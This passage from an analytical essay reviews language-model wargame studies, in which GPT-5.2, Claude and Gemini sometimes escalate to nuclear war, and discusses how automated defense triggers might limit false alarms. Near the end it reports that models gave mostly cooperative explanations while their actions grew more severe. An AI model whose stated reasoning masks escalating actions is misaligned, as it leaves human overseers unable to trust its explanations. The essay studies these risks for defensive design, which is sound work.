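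The experiment measures how often wars break out, not how they spread. Each game ended after the first period in which anyone attacked, so no agent could join a war already under way. The effect of messages is also not entirely clear. Agents could read one another's messages only after the first period, yet 33 of the 34 wars in the games with messaging began during it. Much of the reduction must therefore have come from agents knowing they could communicate, rather than from the messages themselves.

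In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises between two states. Random accidents sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more severe one, and its opponent couldn't tell it was an accident. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident turned a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into an all-out attack, so a mistake is more dangerous when the intended action is already extreme.

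Payne also argues that highly credible opponents escalated faster, which would count against automatic commitments, since they are meant to be believed. The evidence is thin. When Claude played itself, it used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended on the seventh. But GPT-5.2 was about as credible when it played itself, and that game lasted all 40 turns without nuclear use. No third state could enter the fighting in these games, so they don't test whether wars spread.

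### Making models less likely to escalate

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to write out ways of de-escalating before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 percent. Nearly eliminating the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 percent. With either change, the countries' escalation scores were still higher at the end of the fortnight than their average for the whole game.

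*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, also found that appeals to norms strongly reduced escalation. But its measure of escalation included hostile rhetoric and withdrawal from the alliance, so the result doesn't show that such appeals would prevent an attack.

A model that avoids escalation may also deter less. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint and lost all four such games against other models. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether their simulated countries achieved any aim besides limiting escalation. A defender would need to know whether the instructions meant to limit escalation also made it a more attractive target.

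### Designing a trigger that limits a cascade

Narrow conditions reduce the number of events that can set off a response. The Soviet system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, first had to be switched on. It then checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and whether it could still communicate with the country's leaders. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. But an aggressor can avoid meeting narrow conditions, for example by taking territory in small steps or sending troops without insignia.

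A trigger can also require confirmation from a second source. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false alarm on 1 percent of days and detects 95 percent of real attacks. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree reduces false alarms to one day in 10,000, but also reduces detection to about 90 percent of real attacks. Sensors that rely on the same data or base model may make the same mistake, which would remove much of the benefit.

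A graded response begins with automatic steps that a government can reverse, such as sharing intelligence, cutting off trade or sending air defenses, so a false alarm does less damage. But an aggressor may be willing to endure these early steps for the sake of conquest, as Italy endured League of Nations sanctions in 1935. An opponent may also mistake defensive preparations for the start of an attack.

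A delay gives people time to discover a false alarm, but an aggressor that knows about the delay also knows how long it has to seize what it wants. A state that expects the guarantor's forces to attack when the delay ends has a reason to strike them first. Suppose a false alarm starts a countdown against a state that has attacked nobody. The state would lose 40 units if the guarantor attacked, nothing if the guarantor cancelled, and 25 if it struck first. It should wait only if it thinks the guarantor is more than 37.5 percent likely to cancel.

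The chance of cancellation can't be too high either. With the 20 percent threshold used above, anything over 80 percent would destroy the deterrent. The delay is most useful if people can tell false alarms from real attacks, because then only an innocent state can expect the guarantor to cancel.

The language-model games suggest that known deadlines may be especially risky. When Chupilkin told agents that the game would last exactly ten periods, all 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first period. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it had a deadline, though the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without. Keeping the length of a delay secret might reduce the pressure to strike before it ends, but it would also make the threat less clear. As another safeguard, some GPT-5 agents in Chupilkin's games proposed announcing any attack one period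 ahead, though nothing bound them to do so.

Human confirmation is the strongest protection against a false alarm, provided that people are willing to question the machine. They may trust it too much, especially if they have only minutes to decide. Reading a model's explanation may not help, because Solopova and colleagues found that models gave mostly cooperative reasons even as their actions became more severe. Requiring confirmation also brings back the doubt that automation was meant to remove about whether a government will defend its ally, since the government can abandon the ally simply by not approving the response. Letting people cancel a response, without requiring their approval, would preserve more of the deterrent because a government that wanted to stay out would have to order its own forces to stop.
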